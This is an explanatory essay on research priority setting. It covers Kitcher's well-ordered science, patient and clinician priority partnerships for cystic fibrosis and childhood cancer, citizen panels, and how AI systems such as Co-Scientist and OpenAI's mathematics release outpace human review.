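# Human deliberation as a bottleneck on AI-accelerated research agendas

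## What does it mean to set a research agenda by deliberation?

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, a funder or a society chooses to pursue, ranked by priority. Scientists and their funders usually settle it between themselves. In medicine, patients and their families sometimes join clinicians in choosing, and they have now done so twice for cystic fibrosis.

Cystic fibrosis is the most common life-limiting inherited disorder in the UK. It affects the lungs and gut, and treatment with tablets, inhalers and breathing exercises takes several hours a day (Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Adapting the James Lind Alliance priority setting process to better support patient participation*). Patients, relatives and clinicians ran a priority setting partnership (PSP), which follows the model of the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, and produces a Top 10 of unanswered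 questions. They published the list in 2018, with contributions from more than 600 people in over 30 countries. According to the review *Future therapies for cystic fibrosis*, the contributors put reducing the burden of treatment first. Whether exercise could replace chest physiotherapy also ranked high. Two clinical trials, CF STORM and SIMPLIFY, later examined what happens when patients stop taking inhaled drugs that loosen mucus. SIMPLIFY found that stopping either of two such drugs was no worse in the short term than continuing, within the margin the trial allowed.

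After a new class of drugs, the modulators, arrived, the same community checked whether its priorities had changed. *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis* (Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,417 patients and clinicians chose the new Top 10 from 971 new questions and 15 questions from the 2018 exercise.

That makes 986 candidate directions for ten places. A candidate direction is a proposed question, hypothesis or project that nobody has yet chosen for study. There are far more good questions than money and researchers to pursue them, so somebody has to choose. Choosing with reasons is slow because people need time to learn what the candidates are and argue about them, and AI systems can propose candidates far faster than any group can discuss them. When most proposals are never discussed, something other than discussion has decided what happens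 to them, and it becomes unclear whether the group still sets the agenda or only picks from what is left.

### Why the facts do not rank the questions

Setting a research agenda requires argument, because even the best-informed specialist cannot determine how important a question is from facts about lungs or genes alone. Patients therefore need to attend the workshops too.

*Treatment Preference Among People With Cystic Fibrosis* gives a good reason to doubt this. In its discrete choice experiment, 103 adults from a specialist centre judged hypothetical treatments that differed in life expectancy, lung function, inhaled medicines, physiotherapy and a few other respects. On average, ten or more extra years of life influenced their choices most, and a 15% gain in lung function came second. Yet people would give up a substantial part of either to spend less time on treatment, and the sample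 split into three groups that placed very different weights on years and on lung function. They all had the same disease, and no further fact about it would show which group had the weights right.

The experiment was about treatments, not research questions, and it drew on one clinic, but similar reasoning applies to research. A trial is worth running because of the outcomes it might change, so people who value those outcomes differently will value the trial differently. A patient who wants to spend less of her morning on treatment has reason to rank a trial of stopping inhaled drugs first, while one who wants to live longer may rank it much lower.

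A significance judgment is a decision about how much it matters to answer a question, as distinct from whether an answer is true. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has written extensively about who should make such judgments. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) recalls that the natural philosophers of the seventeenth century believed a creator had imprinted general rules on the world, and that a question mattered if it led towards those rules. Without the creator, Kitcher argues, "there is no outside source of value", and people have only their own projects and their efforts to include the projects of others. To show that a true answer may not be worth having, he gives the example of how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients that anyone can acquire, a question that may have a true answer but one that would be disastrous to publish.

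Facts bear on the ranking because they show what research could achieve and whom it would help. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, cite figures from the early 2000s on which malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the global disease burden but received 0.31% of health research funds. The gap seems unjust only to someone who already thinks that suffering counts the same wherever it occurs, a premise Reiss and Kitcher state openly. Under their "fair-share" principle, where diseases are about equally tractable, research money should be allocated according to the suffering each disease causes. Most people would probably accept something like this, but it is a moral principle that data on disease burdens can't establish.

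### Kitcher's ideal procedure

If significance depends on what people want, we need a way to settle it. Kitcher proposes "well-ordered science", which pursues the questions that informed and mutually engaged representatives of all points of view would choose. He rejects leaving the choice to scientists and their funders, because they will tend to overlook needs they do not share. He also rejects an immediate popular vote, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because it gives weight to uninformed opinion. His 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* sets out a procedure for choosing the questions. The steps below follow the philosopher Dale Jamieson's review of the book, *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), in Issues in Science and Technology, and Gaillard (2013), *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate*.

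1. The deliberators begin with different preferences about what science should find out.
2. Scientists inform them about the possible lines of inquiry and what each might mean, for knowledge and for practice. The deliberators revise their first wishes into what Kitcher calls "tutored preferences".
3. They hear one another's preferences and revise again, this time out of respect for what the others want. They aim at a consensus on which issues to address and how much weight each should carry.
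4. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver the outcomes the deliberators hope for.
5. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and the chances to draw up several possible agendas.
6. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

One patient might want more years of life and another fewer hours on the nebuliser. In the third step of Kitcher's procedure, the first patient has to listen to how those hours affect the second, and may change her mind. An opinion poll would leave out this step and just add up their original answers.

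Experts inform the deliberators and forecast outcomes, but they don't say how much an outcome matters. *Well-Ordered Philosophy* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013) quotes a passage from Kitcher's later version, the 2011 book *Science in a Democratic Society*. In that passage, when experts make incompatible forecasts, the deliberators receive all of them, along with the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records. The arbitrator's role is more delicate, because the deliberators can vote only on the agendas that the arbitrator has drawn up. That power is limited because the arbitrator works from weights the deliberators have already fixed and gives them more than one agenda.

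Many scientists worry that such a body would underfund basic research. Kitcher replies that informing the deliberators includes teaching them some history, such as how Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on fruit flies eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of today's medicine. Deliberators might also fund research on a question simply because many people would love to know the answer. Jamieson, who joked that the deliberators could give up cosmology in favour of cosmetology, was not convinced that the procedure guarantees such funding.

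The whole procedure is hypothetical. Kitcher does not propose that anyone convene it. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, collects his statements on the point: in 2001 Kitcher thought that a population-wide imitation would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and at a cost, and in 2011 he called any actual conversation of this type impossible. His deliberators stand for everyone alive and for people not yet born, so it is easy to see why. What he asks is that real institutions, whatever their form, arrive at roughly the agenda that the ideal discussion would have produced. (Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can know what agenda that is.)

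### What real panels can manage

Kitcher suggests some practical steps towards the ideal. He would like to see a systematic account of where the sciences stand and which lines of research look promising, and a review of human needs that includes those of countries too poor to do much research. A representative group would then study both and try to balance the resources. Irzık and Kurtulmus point out in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science* that Kitcher also had a working model in mind, the deliberative polls of the political scientist James Fishkin.

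Real exercises fall short of the ideal. Gaillard compared Kitcher's steps with a public debate on nanotechnology that France held in 2009 and 2010. At first the two were closely alike. A national commission compiled an information file and tested it on a panel of scientists and a focus group of 15 lay citizens. Research bodies, environmental groups, trade unions and others added 51 written contributions, and public meetings followed. But the debate largely failed to reach the general public, and research agencies and universities still chose the actual projects through their ordinary calls for proposals.

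The scope also differed. Kitcher's deliberators weigh every line of research against every other, whereas the French participants discussed only nanotechnology, which the government had picked for them. Gaillard sees the threat of a regress here, because an ideally democratic society would have deliberated about that choice too.

The cystic fibrosis exercise shares this limit. Patients and clinicians could rank the question of how to lighten treatment against other questions about cystic fibrosis, but the exercise was not set up to weigh cystic fibrosis against malaria. Most of the 1,417 participants must also have taken part through surveys, since no workshop could hold that many people. Surveys collect preferences well enough, but they give people little chance to revise their preferences after hearing other people's, which is the part of the ideal that makes it deliberation.

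### Choosing, validating and understanding

Complaints that humans slow science down conflate three limits that the SIMPLIFY trial helps to separate: choosing, validation and understanding. Choosing meant deciding that lighter treatment deserved a trial at all. Validation, which means testing whether a hypothesis or result is correct, meant finding out whether patients who stopped a drug really did no worse. Understanding requires patients and doctors who had no part in the trial to hear of the result and grasp how far it applies (two drugs, over the short term) before anyone stops using an inhaler.

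Kitcher makes much the same distinction when he separates agenda-setting from certification and transmission, and he shows that each can go wrong while the others go well. Agenda-setting fails for diseases of the poor, where the science may be sound but too little of it gets done. His example for certification is the early HIV trials, in which researchers insisted on placebo controls until AIDS activists persuaded them to give way. Transmission fails in climate science, where large parts of the public still do not believe the main conclusions, though they have been thoroughly certified.

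The remedies also differ. Running laboratory trials twice as fast will validate more results, and a good leaflet will help people understand them, but a funder will still have to decide whether a lighter daily burden matters more than an extra year of life. So even if machines removed the limits on validation and understanding, the limit on choosing would remain. It would probably become more restrictive, because more of the candidates would be feasible.

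The separation is imperfect. Deliberators have to understand a candidate at least in outline before they can judge it. On Kitcher's account, they also have a say in validation. They leave the testing to others, but they set how reliable an answer needs to be, because that depends on what people mean to do with it. A parent deciding whether to stop a child's medicine may want stronger evidence than a researcher deciding what to try next.

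### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon's argument about information in general explains why choosing gets harder as proposals become easier to produce. Simon (1971) gave the talk *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* when television and the photocopier were the new sources of excess information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the central passage, which starts with his neighbours' pair of rabbits. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that the recipient bears most of the cost, and he advised his friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them.

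The effort needed to produce a research proposal can drop to almost nothing while the effort needed to consider it stays the same. Deliberation takes a lot of attention because several people have to consider the same proposal at the same time and then answer one another. Deliberative capacity, or deliberative bandwidth, is the number of candidate directions that a group can discuss together, with reasons, in a given time.

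A PSP typically carries 25 to 30 questions into its final workshop, according to *Ideometrics*, an article on methods for ranking ideas. *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* describes a recent exercise with 20 people in the room. If 20 people spend six hours on 30 questions, each question gets 12 minutes, which leaves each person 36 seconds to speak about it. If the same room took on all 986 of the cystic fibrosis questions, each question would get about 22 seconds. Inviting more people does not help, because they share the same six hours. Splitting into smaller groups allows more time per question, but each group then ranks questions without having heard the case for most of the others.

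Groups repeat this deliberation over time. Kitcher expects each generation to revise its judgments of significance, and the cystic fibrosis community revisited its priorities five years after its first list because treatment had changed.

Simon argued that a computer or a new office relieves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. In the passages that *Information and Attention* quotes from his talk, the design question is how much information the system will keep away from everybody else. By that test, a program that adds a thousand proposals to a panel's pile puts more strain on the panel's attention, however good the proposals are. A program that cuts a thousand proposals to thirty relieves the panel, but it also determines which 970 the panel will not discuss.

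## How do patients and citizens set research priorities, and why does it take so long?

Patients and clinicians had to shorten long lists of research questions well before AI systems could write such lists. A priority setting partnership usually collects several hundred questions from the public, and its final workshop has time to discuss about two dozen. The James Lind Alliance (2021) says in the tenth version of its Guidebook that agreeing on a Top 10 typically takes 12 to 18 months.

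The Alliance dates from 2004. It developed its method because drug companies and academic researchers had largely decided which medical questions were studied, while patients and the people treating them often wanted answers to different ones. Companies with a commercial interest therefore cannot vote on the priorities, and researchers can vote only if they are also patients, carers or practising clinicians.

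A recent partnership on cancer in Australian children and adolescents published its numbers for almost every stage. *What Matters Most* (De Silva, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partnership turned 701 submissions into ten priorities between March 2024 and June 2025.

### From open survey to Top 10

A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs each partnership. It usually has about 12 members and meets monthly, and an independent adviser chairs it. The Australian group was twice that size and included seven parents, two adult survivors and four nurses. Its first task was to set the scope, which covered any cancer that begins in childhood or adolescence, at any stage from prevention to life after treatment.

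A partnership sets aside questions that fall outside its scope. *Research priorities for shoulder surgery* (Rangan, Upadhaya and colleagues, 2016) describes a British partnership that received 652 questions and ruled out 248 of them, nearly four in ten, as out of scope. The Australians ruled out 99 of their 701. A steering group is therefore already a filter, which here means any person, rule or model that decides which candidate directions the deliberating group will see. Some partnerships publish the questions they set aside so that others can take them up.

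The next step is an open survey. The Australians tested theirs on 42 people, then kept it open for three months and let each person submit up to five questions. To reach children, a researcher also visited clinics at the Queensland Children's Hospital and asked young patients and their siblings to write or draw what they wondered about. Altogether, 229 people contributed, 29 of them under 18.

Survey answers are often personal stories, so somebody has to turn them into research questions. Ocay, Halpin and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Oriented Priorities for Pediatric Erythromelalgia*, used a modified version of the method for a rare condition that causes burning pain, mostly in the hands and feet. If a respondent wrote only "managing pain", the team would expand it into a question about which treatments work best for pain in young people with the condition. In Australia, three researchers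 sorted the 602 remaining submissions and drafted 93 summary questions. Members of the steering group then held 18 online meetings, where they merged overlapping questions and split those that combined different concerns. They kept checking that the new wording covered the original submissions, and they finished with 49 questions.

The partnership must also check whether research has already answered its questions. The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, a 2023 summary, lists this among the most labour-intensive stages. Between January and March 2025, the Australian team searched ten years of reviews and large studies for answers to its 49 questions. It found no answer to 39 and only partial answers to the other ten, so it kept all 49. The erythromelalgia team did the same check and dropped 18 of its 68 questions.

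An interim vote then produces the shortlist for the workshop to discuss. In Australia 474 people voted over two months, each choosing up to ten of the 49 questions. Caregivers made up well over half of the voters, so the team counted patients, caregivers and professionals separately and took the top seven questions from each group. This gave 16 different questions, compared with seven if the groups had agreed completely and 21 if their choices had not overlapped at all. The steering group added three more that had done well across ages, sexes, cancer types and Indigenous status, bringing the total to 19. The other 30 did not go to the workshop, but the partnership has published them.

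Children and adolescents made up 13% of respondents in the first survey, which collected questions, but only 3% in the second, where people voted on them. De Silva and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a long, wordy questionnaire and partly to less recruitment in clinics.

The workshop took place on Zoom on 27 June 2025, with 27 participants: seven survivors, nine parents and 11 professionals. Everyone had ranked the questions beforehand. They split into three mixed groups, each with a neutral facilitator, and each person named the three questions they rated highest and the three they rated lowest. Each group then debated the questions and settled on a ranking. The facilitators averaged the three rankings, and new groups revised the combined list. Averaging the revised rankings gave the Top 10.

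According to De Silva and colleagues, many participants began with priorities from their own experience and shifted after hearing from others. This part of the process most resembles Kitcher's ideal, though it's hard to tell how much difference the discussion made. The two questions that led the vote still led at the end of the day, so the discussion can only have changed the order of the questions below them. Participants also struggled to mark anything as low priority, because they thought all 19 questions deserved research.

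The three partnerships started with very different numbers of submissions, but the later stages look much alike.

| | Child and adolescent cancer (Australia) | Shoulder surgery (UK) | Erythromelalgia in children (international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted questions | 229 | 371 | 74 |
| Submissions | 701 | 652 | 185 |
| Submissions within scope | 602 | 404 | 184 |
| Questions after first merging | 93 | 143 | 68 |
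| Questions in the interim vote | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Questions at the workshop | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Final priorities | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three put about 50 questions to the vote, whether they had begun with 185 submissions or 701. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) gives 40 to 70 questions as the normal length of this list, presumably because few people would finish a much longer survey. Submissions vary far more, from 323 to 8,227 per partnership. The later stages don't grow with the number of submissions, so a team that receives more has to discard or merge more of them. If 8,227 submissions are reduced to 70 questions, each question represents more than a hundred submissions on average, and whoever does the merging has a great deal of influence over what people can vote for.

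### Where the months go

Sorting and evidence checking, which seem the obvious places to save time, take less of it than coordination does. The James Lind Alliance estimates 20 to 30 working days for the information specialist, who does most of both, and its 2023 summary raised the lower figure to 25. The coordinator, who organises the meetings, publicises the surveys and recruits people for the workshop, works at least one or two days a week throughout. That comes to about 50 days at one day a week for 12 months, and more than 150 at two days a week for 18 months.

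The Australian partnership took roughly 15 calendar months. The two surveys were open for five of those months, the literature searches ran over up to three, and the workshop lasted a day. The rest of the time went on setting up the group, testing the surveys, agreeing the questions and finding participants. If a machine had done the literature searches overnight, the exercise would still have taken about a year.

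Software might also shorten the sorting, but I don't think all of those 18 meetings were clerical work. The survivors, parents and professionals had to decide whether people who used different words wanted to know the same thing. For example, a parent might ask how to get a child back to school after treatment, while a teenager might ask why nobody at school understands. A coding scheme can give an answer about whether to treat these as one question or two, but the people in the meeting may well disagree with it.

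Recruitment is slow for reasons that are harder to remove. The Australian steering group tracked who was responding and sought out people who were missing, such as young patients and families in the Northern Territory. When it advertised the workshop, 83 people expressed interest, and someone had to check that they were real. The team judged 18 of them fraudulent, based on signs such as foreign IP addresses and dead phone numbers.

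A partnership on pressure ulcers, which worked from 2009 to 2013, had a much harder time. Madden and Morley (2016), in *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership*, explain that many people with pressure ulcers are old, frail and unable to leave home, and that no patient group for the condition existed at the time. The organisers therefore had to assemble a group of people to consult. Some members of the steering group joined by Skype because a journey could have made their ulcers worse. Participants also struggled with the word "uncertainty", on which the method depends. Makers of wound-care devices repeatedly offered money and other help, but the partnership refused it to protect its independence. Refusing probably slowed the work, but patients would have had less reason to trust a list that a manufacturer had paid for.

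Some of the delay has little to do with deliberation. The James Lind Alliance says that hardly anyone works on a partnership full time, so the work has to fit around other jobs. The shoulder surgery partnership took 18 months and cost £25,000. Rangan and colleagues call that cost a bare minimum, because they met in their own institution and processed the data themselves. They received just over 650 submissions and thought the breadth of their topic was "probably at the limit of what is practical". A partnership with more money could hire full-time staff and finish sooner without losing anything of value.

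The discussion itself is short. Ocay and colleagues planned 240 minutes of workshop time for 25 questions, or just under ten minutes each. At that pace, discussing the 8,227 submissions of the largest partnership would have taken about 220 six-hour days. Merging submissions makes the task possible, but participants then discuss summaries instead of what people wrote.

Madden and Morley cite a Canadian trial that randomised communities to set priorities for improving chronic care with or without patients. Where patients took part, they and the professionals influenced one another and agreed more on common priorities, but the process cost more and consensus took longer. The trial concerned improvements to care, not research questions, and agreement does not prove that the priorities were better. Still, the trial suggests that some of the extra time goes into people changing each other's minds.

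### Citizen panels

Patients and clinicians already know the disease they are ranking questions about. Citizens who deliberate on research in general usually know much less about their subject at the start, so organisers have to give them time to learn.

The best-known model is the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts over several days and writes a joint report. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held the first in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Panels of roughly 10 to 16 people typically spent two weekends preparing questions before meeting the experts in public. After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under its first biotechnology research programme. So a lay panel could affect what a country studied, at least when it advised on a single subject that parliament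 was about to decide. The Board later lost its public funding and has continued since 2012 as an independent foundation.

In the Dutch project Climate Research in Dialogue, 114 citizens and 41 professionals set priorities for climate research at nine meetings between November 2023 and May 2024. Van der Stoep, Harambam and Willems, who helped run the project, write frankly about what went wrong in *Democratising science?* (2025).

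The team wanted to select participants by lottery, balanced by demographic group and by how close people felt to science. Without access to public records, they sent recruiters into the streets with props to attract attention, and offered 50 euros per event. Too few people signed up, so the team turned to posters, local networks, social media and newspapers, and admitted everyone who registered. The participants still varied considerably in age, gender and education, but many had selected themselves, and people who volunteer to spend days discussing climate research are probably not typical of the Dutch public.

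The order of the meetings was sensible. Citizens first met on their own and worked out which themes mattered to them, starting with their daily lives. Climate researchers and policymakers joined only at the second event, where they took part in the small groups and gave no lectures. Kitcher imagined scientists informing the deliberators early on. Bringing experts in later lowers the risk that their view of the field becomes everyone's starting point, but people may settle on priorities before they know what research can do.

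The participants agreed on priorities under six themes, but the people responsible for the research agenda responded without much enthusiasm. They had mainly hoped for new research questions. They felt that past and current research already broadly covered the priorities, and took this as confirmation that they were doing a good job. They may have been right, but a research programme can include a theme and still give it far less money than citizens would, which a list of themes cannot show. Van der Stoep and colleagues now recommend getting a formal commitment from decision-makers before such a dialogue begins.

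### Twelve thousand questions for Dutch science

The closest thing to a test of overload took place in the Netherlands in 2015. The year before, the government had announced a national research agenda with "a limited number of themes" that would reflect scientific strengths, social needs and economic opportunities. It told a coalition of the country's research and innovation bodies to draw up the agenda through an open process, and the coalition invited anyone to submit a question. According to Molenaar's *A Plurality of Voices*, almost 12,000 questions arrived, far more than the organisers had expected.

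The 12,000 questions were too many for a public meeting to discuss, so juries of leading scientists sorted them into clusters and wrote an overarching question for each. The juries worked under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and its counterpart for younger researchers. Three conferences then discussed the overarching questions, one each from the perspective of science, society and economic competitiveness. Further merging produced 140 questions, about one for every 85 originals. The organisers connected these through 16 "routes", such as personalised medicine, the origin of life, smart industry and the arts.

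It is doubtful whether this counts as choosing. In *National Research Agendas*, de Haas compared 15 countries and found that most had some national list of research themes, nearly all of them far shorter than the Dutch one. France had nine priorities, Germany six, Japan five and Singapore four. South Korea's list was comparatively long, with 30. Countries define a priority at different levels of detail, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, and the 16 Dutch routes look less unusual than the 140 questions. But the routes run from the building blocks of matter to logistics and transport, and the agenda remained open to more, so almost any Dutch research group could probably find a place in it.

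Molenaar defends this breadth. Many academics had feared that an agenda would crowd out curiosity-driven research. He replies that such research already follows agendas set by supervisors, institutes and disciplines, and that planned research also produces lucky discoveries. Others feared that small disciplines would disappear if a few themes were favoured. Molenaar largely shares that worry, because a country with many kinds of research can combine them in unexpected ways and so may do better not to concentrate on a few. These are reasonable arguments, but they are arguments against setting the narrow priorities that the government had originally asked for.

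The politics also favoured breadth. Nearly every party had at some point feared losing money to the others, but the cabinet, the public and most of the research organisations welcomed the agenda. Molenaar credits the open process and the eminence of the juries. Both must have helped, but so must the agenda's breadth, since a list of 140 broad questions took nothing away from anyone.

Scientists took over sorting the public's questions because nobody else could handle this load in the time available, and so they decided how the public's concerns would appear in the agenda. The sorting also postponed most of the hard choices. A cluster on healthy food can include one question about pesticides and another about school lunches without anyone having to decide which deserves the money. Someone, probably a funding panel, will have to decide that later.

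Patient partnerships have a milder form of the same problem. Australia's first priority is how to make childhood cancer treatment safer, less toxic, less traumatic, more effective and fairer in access, which covers a large share of research on treating the disease. Participants noticed this and said much would depend on how researchers interpreted the priorities. The shoulder surgery list was more specific. One of its ten questions compares two types of joint replacement for a particular kind of fracture, and a researcher could begin designing that trial at once. Narrow questions are easier for researchers to act on, but they leave more people's concerns off the list.

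### How far the lists change research

By 2020, more than 100 partnerships had used the James Lind Alliance's method, but Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 questions had been funded. The gap extended beyond the Alliance. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 11 exercises that used various methods, and none had systematically assessed its own effect on policy or practice.

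Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led one, so they had reason to judge partnerships favourably, and the two interviewers had long experience of supporting them. Even so, nobody described a researcher who had changed plans to take up a Top 10 question, or who had dropped a topic because it wasn't on the list. Researchers mostly cited a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they already wanted to do. Some interviewees worried that applicants would claim a favourite project fitted a broad priority, and funders weren't sure how reviewers checked such claims.

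Researchers seem to have responded to national agendas in the same way. De Haas cites research that found an earlier Dutch policy of concentrating money on key themes had only a limited effect on the number of publications in them. He also cites a study that found researchers adept at translating the government's big goals into concrete research of their own. If a priority is broad enough, they can do this without changing their work much.

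Charities that had led a partnership used its priorities to shape their strategy, issue calls for proposals or judge applications, though none of those in the study had decided to fund only Top 10 questions. For outside funders, a Top 10 was one influence among many. Some interviewees thought that the people in a partnership might miss valuable lines of research. One, who had led a partnership from a university, said that some basic science questions would never come up in a partnership, although they could be key to progress.

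The results varied widely. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss counted nine projects that addressed its priorities, from studentships to a feasibility study. Rangan and colleagues mention another partnership that had all ten of its priorities funded. Seven years after a partnership on Lyme disease published its list, no British research had addressed any of the priorities on it. Doctors and patients dispute the nature of chronic Lyme disease, and the patient organisation running the partnership had been unable to recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. The trials of lighter treatment for cystic fibrosis are among the better outcomes, although a trial that follows a Top 10 might have happened without it.

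Success often depended on whether patients stayed involved after the workshop. One partnership on childhood disability had made managing continence problems a high priority, and the National Institute for Health Research, the main public funder of health research in England, invited proposals for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents working with one team of applicants pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families did for themselves at home. The team added home care to its proposal and won the funding, and two of the parents became co-investigators. Another funder wrote a call on a Top 10 question without speaking to anyone from the partnership. The call was so poorly worded that nobody could write a proposal to fit it, and the money went unspent.

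This follow-up adds months or years to the 12 to 18 months, and many partnerships had neither planned nor budgeted for it. By the time they had a Top 10, their funding had ended and their steering groups were exhausted. Having a charity that could continue the work helped. One person had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society supported the eczema list, but cellulitis had no organisation and too few people to keep pressing for its list.

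## How many candidate directions do AI systems produce, and how many do people review?

The largest James Lind Alliance partnership received 8,227 submissions. Google's Co-Scientist AI system scored nearly five times as many candidates in a single project on new uses for old drugs, and doctors reviewed 78 of the resulting proposals. Mathematics now has a similar gap between what AI produces and what people have read. In both the drug project and mathematics, though, people chose the problems before the AI started, and the totals overstate how much of the output is new.

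### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents built on Google's Gemini language models. A scientist first writes down a research goal and any constraints, such as which laboratory techniques to use. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another looks for errors and checks whether anyone has already published the same idea. A third runs a tournament in which the model simulates debates about pairs of hypotheses, and the winner of each debate gains rating points, as in chess. Other agents group similar hypotheses, rewrite the leading ones and pass common criticisms back for the next round. The scientist can step in at any time, but the final output is an overview of the hypotheses that did best.

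For the drug project, the team gave Co-Scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. Going by the sample sizes in Gottweis and colleagues' report, the system scored 40,696 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave four in five of them a 1 or a 2. A pair went forward only if it scored at least 4 and did almost perfectly on a separate check against a public database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. An oncologist then removed proposals that looked clinically implausible or fell outside the reviewers' expertise. Nine cancer and blood specialists, split into two groups, assessed the remaining 78 proposals, about one for every 520 pairs scored.

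The oncologist's exclusions were partly judgments about what the search was for. Pamidronate, a bone-strengthening drug, helped patients whose cancer had spread to their bones, but the oncologist excluded it because it mostly reduced fractures and bone pain and did little to the tumour itself. That makes sense in a search for drugs that attack cancer, but a patient with bone pain might have wanted the search to include drugs that relieve symptoms.

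The team ran laboratory tests for one of the 34 cancers, acute myeloid leukaemia. If the scored pairs were split evenly, each cancer would have about 1,200. Oncologists saw the 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia and chose five to test on cells, and three worked. In a second search, limited to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, experts picked three candidates, and one worked. The team also tested seven drug combinations, with mixed results. Gottweis and colleagues describe these tests as an early check that can't replace animal studies or clinical trials. One of the successful drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients.

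People were therefore involved at the start, when they chose to focus on cancer and picked the list of drugs, and again near the end, when a few dozen candidates were left. The system did nearly all the sorting in between. In the Australian partnership on childhood cancer, by contrast, people read all 701 submissions before anyone voted.

A smaller experiment compared the system's choices with a scientist's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, he picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring. One of those, vorinostat, was already an approved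 cancer drug.

Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better. If two of the five worked and both sides had picked at random, both successes would have been among the system's three picks 30% of the time. Peltz is also a co-author of the Co-Scientist paper. That paper reports that experts selected the three top-ranked biological targets, so the system's picks were not entirely its own. Peltz had already decided that liver fibrosis was worth the effort, so the comparison covered only the search for a drug to treat it.

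The same is true of Co-Scientist's best-known result. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance between species. Before they published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations, the first of which matched his team's finding. Having that idea at the start would have saved years, as Google DeepMind points out, but the system could not establish that its first explanation was right and its second was wrong, which Penadés knew from his team's experiments.

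### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can often test a proof without a laboratory, so mathematics gives an early view of how much AI systems produce when physical experiments don't slow them down. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 "result families" of related papers. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

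OpenAI chose which problems to spend computing time on and which results to release, but mathematicians had already chosen which questions to record. Somebody had thought each of the 4,000 open problems worth writing down, in one case as long ago as the 1940s. In that sense the release added few candidate directions, though it added many claimed answers to existing questions.

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. It then used millions of dollars' worth of computing on them. A competitor's progress is a good commercial reason to work on a problem, but it doesn't make the answer more valuable to mathematics.

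Mathematicians have so far coped by sampling the results and partly by relying on software. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalised in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. OpenAI gave that figure alongside a total of 719 manuscripts, presumably the original 722 minus three it had withdrawn. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the withdrawals came the day after the release, when a sign error turned out to invalidate one paper and affect two others. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements and citations.

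That speed suggests that public scrutiny can catch some errors within days. But a program like Lean checks only whether a proof follows from its formal assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result matters, and they have to be able to understand the paper. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

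An earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, suggests how long review could take. The company selected ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts went through the nearly 250-page paper over the following days and concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The October release has 372 families of results. Major results in mathematics usually need months or years of review, but even if one specialist could review each family in a month, the whole release would take 31 years of one person's time. Many people can share that work, but only a handful may be qualified to review a given problem, and they have their own research to do.

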